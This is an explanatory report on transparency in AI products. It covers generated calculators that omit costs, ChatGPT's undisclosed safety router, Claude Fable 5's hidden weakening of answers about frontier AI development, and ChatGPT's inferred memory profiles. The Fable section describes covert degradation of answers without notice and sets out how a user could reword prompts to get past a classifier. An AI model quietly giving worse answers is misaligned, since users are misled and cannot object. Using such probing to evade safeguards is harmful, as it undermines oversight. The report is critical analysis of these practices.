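Here P is the $300,000 loan, r is the monthly interest rate (0.065 divided by 12) and n is the number of payments, 360. The payment M comes to about $1,896. The arithmetic is right, but the buyer would also owe $450 a month in property tax and insurance, which brings her monthly cost to about $2,346. If she can spend $2,000 a month, the calculator's figure is $104 below her limit, but her full cost is $346 above it. After setting aside the $450, she could afford a loan of only about $245,000.

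The calculator's term and rate are also assumptions, but it shows both on sliders she can change. Its hidden assumption is that "cost" means only repaying the loan with interest. She could try every position of every slider without discovering this. If she checked the result on another calculator with the same assumption, she would get $1,896 again and probably trust it more.

She will notice the gap only if she already knows about the other costs or sees a sign of them on the page. A label such as "loan and interest only" would be enough. An empty box for tax and insurance would be better, because she could also enter the missing amount.

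The prototype's instructions might make that box less likely, because they require the model to design around data it can fetch and to remove any control that has no working service behind it. Without an address, the model could not look up the property tax. It could still let the buyer type in a figure, but leaving tax out would also satisfy the instructions.

Leaving out tax and insurance is sometimes right. Someone comparing two loans for the same house would usually pay the same tax and insurance with either, so the extra boxes would only add clutter. The omission matters when the buyer wants to know whether she can afford the house. She did not say which she was doing, so the system had to infer it.

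### Screens that nobody else sees

A bank's mortgage calculator can have the same flaw, but everyone who visits the bank's website sees the same calculator. A journalist can test it, a customer can send a friend the link, and one complaint can lead the bank to correct it for everyone. Southern (2026), in *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages*, suggests that generated interfaces could draw people away from such pages.

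Results are harder to compare when each person gets a different page. Suppose the buyer's partner asks the same question and gets a calculator that includes tax and insurance. The buyer sees $1,896 and the partner sees $2,346, so they may think they have found two different loan offers. This can happen even if they type identical words, because the model's output varies and the prototype also uses location and date. Systems that use a profile of each user could add further differences.

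Keeping a record is difficult too. A screenshot would preserve the $1,896 but not the formula, the instructions or the model version that produced it. Nielsen calls these pages "cheap, disposable UI", made for one need and then discarded. That is a little too strong for Google's product. *Meet AI Mode* says users can revisit past searches, and in May Google announced longer-lasting dashboards for tasks such as planning a wedding, initially for paying subscribers in the United States. But reopening the mortgage search would help the buyer prove what happened only if it brought back the same page with the figures she had entered.

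An auditor cannot inspect one generated calculator and assume that the others work the same way. Suppose that 5% of the calculators generated from a given prompt omit tax without any notice. An auditor who generated 20 would have a 36% chance of missing the problem, and would need 59 to reduce that chance below 5%. A different wording, location or model might have a different error rate, so the auditor would have to repeat the test for each. The code that reports errors to the provider would not catch this omission, because a calculator that omits tax still runs without errors.

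Generated pages also have advantages for an auditor. Each is a single web page with accompanying files, so a provider could keep an exact copy and give the user a link to it. The provider could also correct many future pages at once by adding an instruction to list excluded costs, whereas the owners of thousands of separate websites would each have to fix their own calculators.

The buyer has limited ways to complain. Google asks people to report AI Mode's mistakes with a thumbs up or thumbs down so it can improve the product. Her rating might improve later answers, but it would not correct her budget or tell her who was responsible for the omission.

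These difficulties would also make it harder to catch manipulative design, which steers people towards choices that benefit someone else. For example, a generated hotel booking page could leave out a free-cancellation filter, and the user would have no standard version to compare it with. The prototype's instructions do not include favouring any seller, but neither study included a question about whether a page had steered people. Google's researchers also wanted the human-made pages to serve users without outside considerations such as search rankings, but a company that earns much of its money from advertising will not always build pages under those conditions.

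### Giving users more control over generated pages

Ben Shneiderman, who argued for visible controls in the 1997 debate, wants to put them beside the prompt. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) observes that a blank box gives little help to people who have not worked out what they want. He proposes that users begin with an ordinary request and then refine it with checkboxes, sliders and menus. His one mock-up offers choices of goal, style, tone and format for a piece of writing. It relies on people finding it easier to recognise an option than to recall it.

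A mortgage panel could include a checkbox for tax and insurance, which would remind the buyer of a cost she had not thought to mention. Somebody still has to decide which checkboxes to include. Shneiderman would let AI customise the panels, but a model that leaves tax out of the calculator may also leave it out of the panel. He also believes panels would clarify users' responsibility for the results. That is reasonable when the options are complete, but less fair to a buyer whose panel omitted insurance.

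Shneiderman reports no user test. He points to the success of similar controls on airline, hotel and restaurant websites, where designers know in advance what customers need to specify. The information scientist Chirag Shah, whose correspondence with him appears in the paper, suggested a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt.

*AlignUI* (Liu, Sra and Xiao, 2026) instead tries to predict which controls people will like. It uses 720 preferences from 50 people who tried different controls for eight image-editing tasks and chose those that seemed most predictable, most efficient and best for exploring possibilities. For a new task, a language model looks up similar tasks in this collection and chooses controls based on those preferences. More than 70 other people judged its choices for six new tasks and preferred them to those the model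 made without the collection.

That result comes from simple tasks, such as changing an image's tint or positioning a logo. Participants also saw the model's reasons for recommending each control, so some may have preferred a control because its explanation was better. The method might show whether the mortgage buyer would rather set the interest rate with a slider or a text box, but it would not add the missing tax.

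People's tastes also differ too much for a design based on average preferences to suit everyone. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens. Any two judges agreed on the better screen only about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. Peng and colleagues note that a company cannot provide settings for screens that do not exist yet. Their system instead learns a new user's taste from eight comparisons and earlier users' preferences. In a test with 12 new users, participants preferred its pages to the alternatives, including pages based on their own written preferences. But as such a system improves, users' screens will look less alike, which makes errors harder to find by comparing them.

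Kim and colleagues come closest to dealing with the buyer's problem. Their experimental system, Ditto, generates a page, identifies decisions that the user did not specify, and marks some of them. It uses an "assumed" tag to tint a value it has inferred, such as a weekly budget, and the user can edit the value in place. Other marks offer alternatives or leave a slot for the user to fill. A mortgage page could show "tax and insurance: $0 (assumed)".

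Twelve people used Ditto for three tasks each. They acted on 139 of the 330 marks they saw, or 42%. Of the preferences they rated, 63% had occurred to them only when they saw the mark. One participant said that without the marks, they would probably have been satisfied and simply used the page. People welcomed the marks they ignored almost exactly as much as those they acted on, sometimes because seeing an alternative confirmed that the original was fine. They responded to 50% of the more prominent marks and 37% of the less prominent ones, though some found the more prominent marks annoying. Three participants then used Ditto for several more days, and two of them valued the marks partly as a way to check what it was doing.

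Ditto can still fail to mark the decision that matters. A language model selects which decisions to mark, and it leaves out those that follow a clear convention. Many people would consider it conventional for a mortgage calculator to show only the loan payment, so Ditto might leave the $450 unmarked. Kim and colleagues did not compare Ditto with a similar system without marks, or measure whether people did their tasks better. A more direct test would give people the mortgage calculator with or without the "assumed" tag and ask them what the house would cost each month.

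## ChatGPT's automatic choice of model

ChatGPT's model router, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, made it hard for users to tell which model had written an answer. In September OpenAI also began using the router to move emotional conversations away from the model a user had chosen. By late 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn most of the switching meant to improve answers but kept the switching meant for safety.

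### How the router worked

GPT-5 was a group of models under one name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, answered harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and any intention the user stated, such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model answered instead.

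OpenAI kept training the router using data on when users switched models themselves, which answers people preferred, and how often answers were correct. It disclosed little else about the router, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the architecture among the details OpenAI withheld.

Users' behaviour is weak evidence of whether the router chose the right model. Someone who gets a confident but wrong answer from the fast model has no reason to switch if they don't realise that a slower one might have done better. Unless OpenAI checked the answer separately, the router's training could count this case as a success for the fast model.

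OpenAI promoted automatic model selection to users mainly as a convenience. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told them that they no longer had to choose the "right" model for a task. The choice had been a burden because names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini don't show what each model does best. TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT* (2025) adds that automatic selection could let OpenAI improve the underlying models without making users adjust to constant visible changes.

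Routing can also save time and computing power. Suppose a reasoning answer takes ten times as much computing power as a fast one, and one question in ten needs it. Ten questions would take 100 units if the reasoning model answered them all, but only 19 with perfect routing. OpenAI did not list cost among the router's signals, but the saving gives any provider a reason to send borderline questions to the fast model.

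### The loss and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 (Engadget, *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*). *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes a weekend of protest from customers, some of whom had treated the older models as therapists or friends.

The router also malfunctioned on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem less capable, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. People who tried GPT-5 during the fault had no way of knowing that the router was affecting the answers they got.

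Repairing the router would not have satisfied people who missed GPT-4o's manner, because the router chose only among GPT-5's own models.

OpenAI relented within days. By 11 August, paying users could turn GPT-4o back on in their settings, according to TidBITS. The next day, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for paying users, and that people could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. OpenAI still expected most users to want Auto.

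The technology news site The Decoder reported that hovering over the Regenerate button now showed which model had produced an answer. This partly kept Altman's promise, though only for users who thought to hover there. The site also observed that when the router chose badly, users had to go back to choosing a model themselves, which echoes Tesler's law.

### Switching models for safety

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced a different use for the router. The router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

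OpenAI had good reason to worry about how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. According to The Decoder, the company had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that spring after users noticed that the model had become more flattering and affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones.

Users discovered the new switching themselves. On 27 September a post on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model the user had not chosen. The evidence came from data passing between ChatGPT's servers and the user's device, which included labels for the model behind each reply.

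In a response reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which could switch models partway through a conversation that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the router assessed each message separately, that any switch from the default model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

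In the most detailed account by a user, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined network data from 48 exchanges. The user had named ChatGPT Nexus. The message "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety.

| | What OpenAI confirmed | What users inferred from network data |
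|---|---|---|
| What triggered a switch | Signs of acute distress, and later sensitive and emotional topics | Harmless praise, affection and questions about the model's persona could also do it |
| Which model took over | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 model designed for these topics | One labelled gpt-5-chat-safety, and perhaps another, gpt-5-a-t-mini, for requests that might be illegal |
| How long it lasted | Routing worked message by message | Some messages in a conversation switched and others did not |

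Lex overstates the evidence by calling it irrefutable. The data show that replies to some harmless messages carried a different model's label, but not how often this happened to other people or which feature of a message caused it. The two requests to distil a reply differed in praise, use of a name and wording, and may have followed different messages. A better test would send each version many times at the same point in the same conversation.

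On 3 October OpenAI began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, when a user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant with help from mental health experts, and said that it now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. It could also reply sooner. This weakened the original argument for using a slower model, but there was still a reason to switch people away from older models, such as GPT-4o, that had not had the update.

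### Overriding the user's choice

Paying users objected that OpenAI had sold them a choice of model and then overridden it. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users could not turn the switching off and that it was unclear when it happened. One user called the model menu "UI theater".

The objection is strongest for users who had deliberately picked GPT-4o. Users of Auto had already let ChatGPT choose the model, though they probably expected it to choose by difficulty rather than mood. Lex's complaint is mostly about messages intended for Auto, so it concerns the lack of notice more than ChatGPT overriding a user's choice.

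Some unnecessary switches are unavoidable because acute distress is rare. Suppose one message in 200 comes from someone in acute distress, and the router flags 90% of these messages and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it would switch 45 correctly and 199 by mistake, so about four in five switches would be wrong.

The router might still be worth using. Under Horvitz's 1999 rule, acting on an 18% chance of being right makes sense if a correct switch does at least four and a half times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. A better reply to someone thinking about suicide could easily meet that threshold. Switching is harder to justify for affectionate or merely emotional messages, where a different model may help too little to make up for the annoyance.

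OpenAI's announcements described no way to dispute a misreading. The company has given users more help with other automatic judgements. In January 2026, when OpenAI began estimating which accounts belonged to people under 18, it let users check whether the teenage safeguards applied to them and let adults correct a mistake by verifying their age with a selfie. OpenAI also promised in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* to notify people of temporary usage restrictions, and to restore access if they contacted Support and it found no violation.

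Those procedures would suit the safety router less well. An age estimate affects an account until someone corrects it, whereas the router may switch models for a single reply, and the conversation would be over by the time Support reviewed a complaint. A button to resend the message to the model the user chose would be quicker. It would also let someone in real danger bypass the protection with one click. OpenAI might therefore reasonably withhold the button when the signs of danger are strong, but that reason would not apply to a user who had said "That's amazing".

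### Telling users only when they ask

Turley's promise that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked gave users some transparency, but they had to suspect a switch before they would ask. Suppose a novelist is drafting a funeral scene with GPT-4o and types her character's lines in the first person. The router treats the grief as her own and sends the message to another model, whose reply is stiffer than the earlier ones. She may blame her wording or decide that GPT-4o has got worse, and neither explanation would lead her to ask which model replied.

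If she did ask, the answer could mislead her. The router evaluates each message separately, and "Which model are you?" isn't emotional, so GPT-4o might answer and truthfully name itself even though another model had written the reply she was wondering about. Turley promised the name of the active model, not a record of which model wrote each earlier reply.

Even if each check reliably showed which model had replied, a user would have to keep checking. If three of the 40 replies in a conversation came from another model and she checked five at random, she would have only a 34% chance of finding at least one of the three. Office 2000's short menus also hid commands, but they showed an arrow for revealing them.

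The users who exposed the safety router were unusual in knowing how to inspect network data, and they succeeded only because OpenAI included the model's label in that data. Their work helped everyone else, since Turley's explanation followed a day later. But a company could remove such labels at any time.

If a clearer notice announced that ChatGPT had detected a crisis, someone in distress could feel judged and might reword the next message to avoid detection. A small model name beside every reply would largely avoid this, because it would appear in ordinary conversations too and would not give the reason for a switch. The novelist could then see that a different model had written the stiff reply and decide whether to try again.

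However, a model's name would not reveal every change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at its Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It unintentionally reduced the Extended setting too, so people who chose Extended got less thinking under the same model name and setting until OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

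### The router and its notices by late 2026

OpenAI began to drop automatic switching for difficult questions in December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. Users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan now got the fast model unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI said this was to "maximize choice". It probably also reduced how much costly reasoning these users consumed, since many people never use the controls they have, as Mackay found with Unix users.

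In March 2026 OpenAI moved automatic switching into a "Configure" menu, where paying users could turn it on or off. The Decoder's report on the change described routing as a long-standing sore spot for the company and said that many users had found it opaque. On 14 September OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for the Plus and Pro plans. Business customers kept a version of it as a setting called "Higher intelligence", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

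When someone selects GPT-6, which OpenAI began rolling out in ordinary chats in October 2026, moving the menu's slider now mostly changes how long one model thinks. That model, GPT-6 Sol, handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and only the Pro level uses another model. This comes close to OpenAI's plan in the GPT-5 system card to soon combine the fast and reasoning models into one.

ChatGPT still changes models when people reach a usage limit. In April and July 2026, OpenAI introduced mini models for this purpose but left them out of the menu, so users could receive answers from a model they could not select. By the end of October, ChatGPT automatically moved subscribers to the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium setting when they used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. For other thinking limits, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available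 model". ChatGPT shows users when their allowance will reset, if known, but OpenAI does not promise on its help page that it will name the replacement model.

OpenAI also kept safety switching after it retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the dispute, from ChatGPT in February 2026. When it ended the other automatic switching in September, it added that ChatGPT could still switch "for safety purposes". It did not describe what triggers a switch, name the models that take over or promise to notify users. Its October 2025 release notes had repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

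OpenAI responds more visibly to some other safety concerns. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model when it launched in September 2026, came with monitoring for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. If the monitoring detects such a case, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide how to proceed.

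## Claude Fable 5's invisible limits on AI development requests

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a limit that would make its new model, Claude Fable 5, less effective at helping with some requests about building advanced AI, without telling users. The limit left no clue in the network data, unlike OpenAI's safety router, which moved ChatGPT conversations to another model whose label users could find there. Anthropic ended the secrecy a day later but kept the limit.

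### What Anthropic announced

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Because anyone could use Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers, which automatically check for risky requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document released with both models on 9 June, lists the categories they cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its output, and frontier AI development.

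In the first three areas, the safeguards were visible from the start. If a classifier flagged a request in the Claude app, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. More than 95% of Fable sessions had no such fallback, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes. Fallbacks also measurably reduced performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs hit a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

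Anthropic treated frontier AI development differently. Fable 5 would still answer requests such as designing specialised AI chips or the infrastructure for training large language models itself, but Anthropic would weaken its help by changing the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small set of its parameters. Users would not see these changes. Anthropic has since removed the passage describing this limit from the card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes part of it, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes the rest. The passage stated that Claude would "still respond helpfully", but did not specify how much worse the answers would be.

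Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger for those organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests. AI companies probably use Claude more than average, which would lower the figure.

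Anthropic said it imposed the limits because Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* adds that the company reportedly wanted to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in chips and language models.

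The limit also served Anthropic's commercial interests, since it would hinder rivals. The system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one heading. A user who received a weakened answer had no way to know it had been weakened, or to judge which motive had mattered more.

### The objections and the reversal

People learned of the limit by reading the system card. In the Hacker News thread *System Card*, a reader quoted the passage about it 52 minutes after someone posted the document. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places the passage on page 13. Some journalists still missed the disclosure, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation did not disclose the restriction and that Fable 5 was quietly passing requests to a lesser model.

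There is little evidence that anyone detected the limit from Fable 5's answers. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that filters were already affecting its programming work on AI chips. But Fable 5 also had visible filters, and the complaint doesn't establish which kind the firm encountered.

Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade answers without telling the user. Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, was appalled by the underhand way he could lose access to a leading model for his work. He had found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating, but thought Anthropic had the right to use them.

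Others objected to the limit itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI. Howard argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He thought this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the technology from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects include some AI development. Telling users about the limit would not resolve either objection. Willison welcomed the later move to visible limits but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

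Some commentators were less critical. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, whether its motives were safety, competition or both. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, focused on how well the model performed rather than on the restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and so was not a neutral observer, also praised the release but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

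On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it would make the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post in which Anthropic explained the mistake to developers. Anthropic wrote that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake). The company now thought that users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why.

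### The case for an invisible limit

A determined user can learn from a visible limit what to work around. Suppose an engineer at a rival company asks how to coordinate training across thousands of chips and sees a notice that Opus has answered. She removes the number of chips and tries again. If the notice returns, she splits the question into parts. Once the notice stops appearing, she knows she has got past the classifier. Anthropic can then flag a wider range of wordings, but that will also flag more harmless questions.

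With an invisible limit, she would not know whether her rewording had worked, so Anthropic could leave the classifier narrow and let through some harmless requests that a broader one would catch. The spokesperson acknowledged this drawback of the reversal, warning that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

The advantage depends on rivals being unable to recognise a weakened answer. After the system card came out, they knew to look for one. A well-funded laboratory could compare Fable 5's advice with another company's model, or have an experienced engineer check it. A student would find this harder. The limit might therefore have misled students, whom Anthropic had least reason to worry about, more easily than the competitors it had in mind.

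Anthropic has since begun charging for some blocked requests as another way to discourage probing. By October 2026, the charge applied to requests that its classifiers blocked before Claude had produced any output, if the reason was biology, copying the model or frontier AI development. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It applies to users whose requests are blocked by mistake as well as to rival engineers testing the limits.

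### When the classifier is wrong

An invisible limit does the most harm to people it wasn't meant to affect. For example, a doctoral student might ask why her small model keeps failing when she trains it on several machines. If the classifier mislabels her question as frontier development and Fable 5 recommends a plausible but poor fix, she could spend a week on it and then abandon her design. A refusal would harm her less because she would ask someone else.

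She also cannot complain about a limit if she doesn't know it affected her. She might report a bad answer, but Anthropic would receive many such reports about ordinary mistakes.

Anthropic says the limit affects 0.03% of requests, or 300 in a million. The other figures here are hypothetical. Suppose half of those 300 requests are misjudged and each comes from a different person. Then 150 users get worse answers for no good reason, and Anthropic receives no complaints that would help it estimate its error rate. Now suppose a visible limit has to be broader, so it flags 600 requests to catch the same 150 that Anthropic wants to stop. If one in ten of the 450 wrongly flagged users reports the mistake, Anthropic receives 45 complaints.

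| Per million requests | Invisible, narrow limit | Visible, broader limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 600 |
| Flagged correctly | 150 | 150 |
| Flagged by mistake | 150 | 450 |
| Wrongly affected users who know about it | 0 | 450 |
| Reports of a mistaken flag | 0 | 45 |

The visible limit makes three times as many mistakes in this example, but each may do less harm. A user sent to Opus 4.8 may lose a few minutes, whereas the student lost a week. If an unnoticed mistake does more than three times as much harm as a noticed one, the visible limit does less harm overall, even before Anthropic learns anything from the 45 reports.

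Those reports would show Anthropic which harmless questions the classifier mistakes for dangerous ones. Anthropic could not measure the error rate from them alone, because most wrongly flagged users stay silent and some correctly flagged users will complain too.

Anthropic could also have its staff review a sample of flagged requests without waiting for users to complain. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model's classifiers require Anthropic to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days. But a reviewer might not be able to tell from the text whether a question about training came from a doctoral student or a rival laboratory. In its post on the reversal, Anthropic claimed "very few false positives" for the invisible limit but gave no rate. The estimate of 0.03% is not a false-positive rate, because it counts all affected requests, including those the classifier judged correctly.

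### A warning in the system card and a notice with the answer

Anthropic could fairly point out that it publicly disclosed the limit on the day of the release, with an estimate of its reach. Disclosure of this kind lets customers choose another product before they rely on this one, and lets people who will never use Fable 5 for AI development criticise the policy. The reversal came quickly because one reader could show everybody the same published paragraph. Notices alone would not have allowed this, because each user would have seen only their own blocked requests, not how many other people the policy affected.

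But even a user who had read all 319 pages could not tell whether a particular answer was weaker because of the limit. If the answer came with a notice, the student could discard the advice, reword her question, ask another company's model or report the mistake.

Telling users that a limit exists, but not when it applies, can also make them suspicious of answers the provider has not altered. Suppose Claude gives poor answers to 2% of requests for ordinary reasons. A million requests would then produce 20,000 such answers, compared with 300 weakened by the limit. Most people who blamed the limit for a bad answer would be wrong, although those at an AI company where it affected 30% of requests would usually be right. Neither group could find out whether the limit was responsible. Anthropic had also already lost some of its users' trust that year by making unannounced changes to its programming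 tool, Claude Code.

A company can also remove a disclosure after publishing it. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted in the changelog that it had replaced the original safeguards. The section on the model's welfare still mentions that they involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. The card no longer includes the 0.03% estimate or the statement that users would not see the limit, so readers have to find a copy of the earlier text, such as Willison's.

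### What users see now

In September 2026 Anthropic released an updated model, Claude Fable 5.1. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model names biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas but does not mention AI development. The help page does mention it and, for both Fable models, lists distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and some low-level programming for non-standard chips.

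When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the app switches to Opus, notifies the user, and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a less capable model. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

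The notice doesn't always make the cause of a switch obvious. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of the user, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Users who believe the classifier made a mistake can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to narrow the safeguards. The company also has verification programs that give approved users more access for cybersecurity and biology, but the help page describes no similar program for AI developers.

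Users still have to take Anthropic's word that it no longer weakens answers invisibly. The model label on each answer would not show whether it had been weakened, since Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers. To check, an outside tester would have to compare the public model with a copy without the limit on the same AI development tasks, and Anthropic would have to supply that copy.

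## ChatGPT's memory and the profiles that assistants infer

ChatGPT can give two people different advice when they ask the same model the same question, because it may use what it has stored about each of them. OpenAI introduced this feature, called memory, in April 2024. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it also adds information to their requests that they did not type and may not know about.

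### How ChatGPT carries information between conversations

A language model does not by itself retain information from one conversation to the next. The product has to store that information and add it to the model's input.

ChatGPT originally kept information between chats in a list of saved memories, which the user can read. If someone writes "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", ChatGPT adds a note to the list and uses it in later chats. It can also add notes without being asked.

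In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many past chats and writes its own account of the user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process can revise a memory as time passes, from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A more capable version, released in June 2026, keeps a broad summary up to date, though some users can switch back to the older list.

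ChatGPT looks for stored information when this is likely to improve its answer to a new message. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of someone who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT can also use remembered details to word a web search, so a person's diet may affect which restaurants it finds.

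*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna et al., 2026) distinguishes remembering from inferring. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for help with an e-mail requesting sick leave. The assistant is remembering if it notes her request, but if it concludes that she has a chronic illness or a difficult manager, it is inferring something she never mentioned.

### Willison's dog in a pelican costume

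The programmer Simon Willison discovered by accident that ChatGPT's summary of him could affect an unrelated request. He uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before.

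Willison (2025) then used a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary, as he describes in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. It covered his programming work, his cooking, his fondness for pelicans and his habit of cross-checking information. It also listed his account as 237 weeks old and nine of his last 121 messages as "bad interaction quality". A model can make mistakes when it reproduces hidden text, but it is unlikely to invent details this specific. An investigation by Johann Rehberger had also concluded that ChatGPT inserted such a summary into every new chat.

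Willison removed the sign with one more request. The summary caused a bigger problem when he tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could work out where a photograph was taken. He realised that the model could infer from earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay, so he had to rerun the experiment.

He thought the summary was mostly sensible, but objected to ChatGPT using it without his explicit permission. He had been able to browse the older saved memories and delete unhelpful ones. He wanted to limit memory to a particular project, and OpenAI released that option in August 2025.

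### What users can now see, correct and delete

Users no longer need a special prompt to see a summary. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that in 2026 OpenAI added a readable memory summary and a list called Sources, which shows what ChatGPT used to personalise an answer. The table lists the main controls from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, though not every account has all of them.

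| Where the information appears | What the user can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Read, edit or delete each item | Mentions in past chats, and possibly logs for up to 30 days |
| Memory summary | Type a correction or select "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or e-mail the information came from |
| Past chats | Delete a chat | Any saved memory ChatGPT made from it |
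| Connected apps | Disconnect the app | Past chats that already used its content |
| Sources, below some answers | Open an item or mark it as not relevant | Influences that Sources does not list |

OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". A user could therefore check both and still miss something ChatGPT has wrong about them.

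Removing a fact can take several steps. Suppose someone discusses her divorce with ChatGPT, uploads the settlement and connects her Gmail account. To remove the subject, she would have to delete any saved memory of it, every chat that mentions it and the uploaded file, check the summary, and disconnect Gmail. In 2025 Willison found that archiving a chat kept it from influencing other chats. That may no longer be enough, since OpenAI now lists archived chats among the places to clear.

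Users can also turn memory off, or choose "Unpersonalized" before starting a temporary chat. OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### What ChatGPT chooses to remember

ChatGPT saves most memories without an explicit request from the user, although OpenAI's explanation of the settings describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from users who had obtained their records under European data protection law. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request, such as one containing "remember" or "store". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. A search for particular words could miss some requests, but probably too few to change the overall result.

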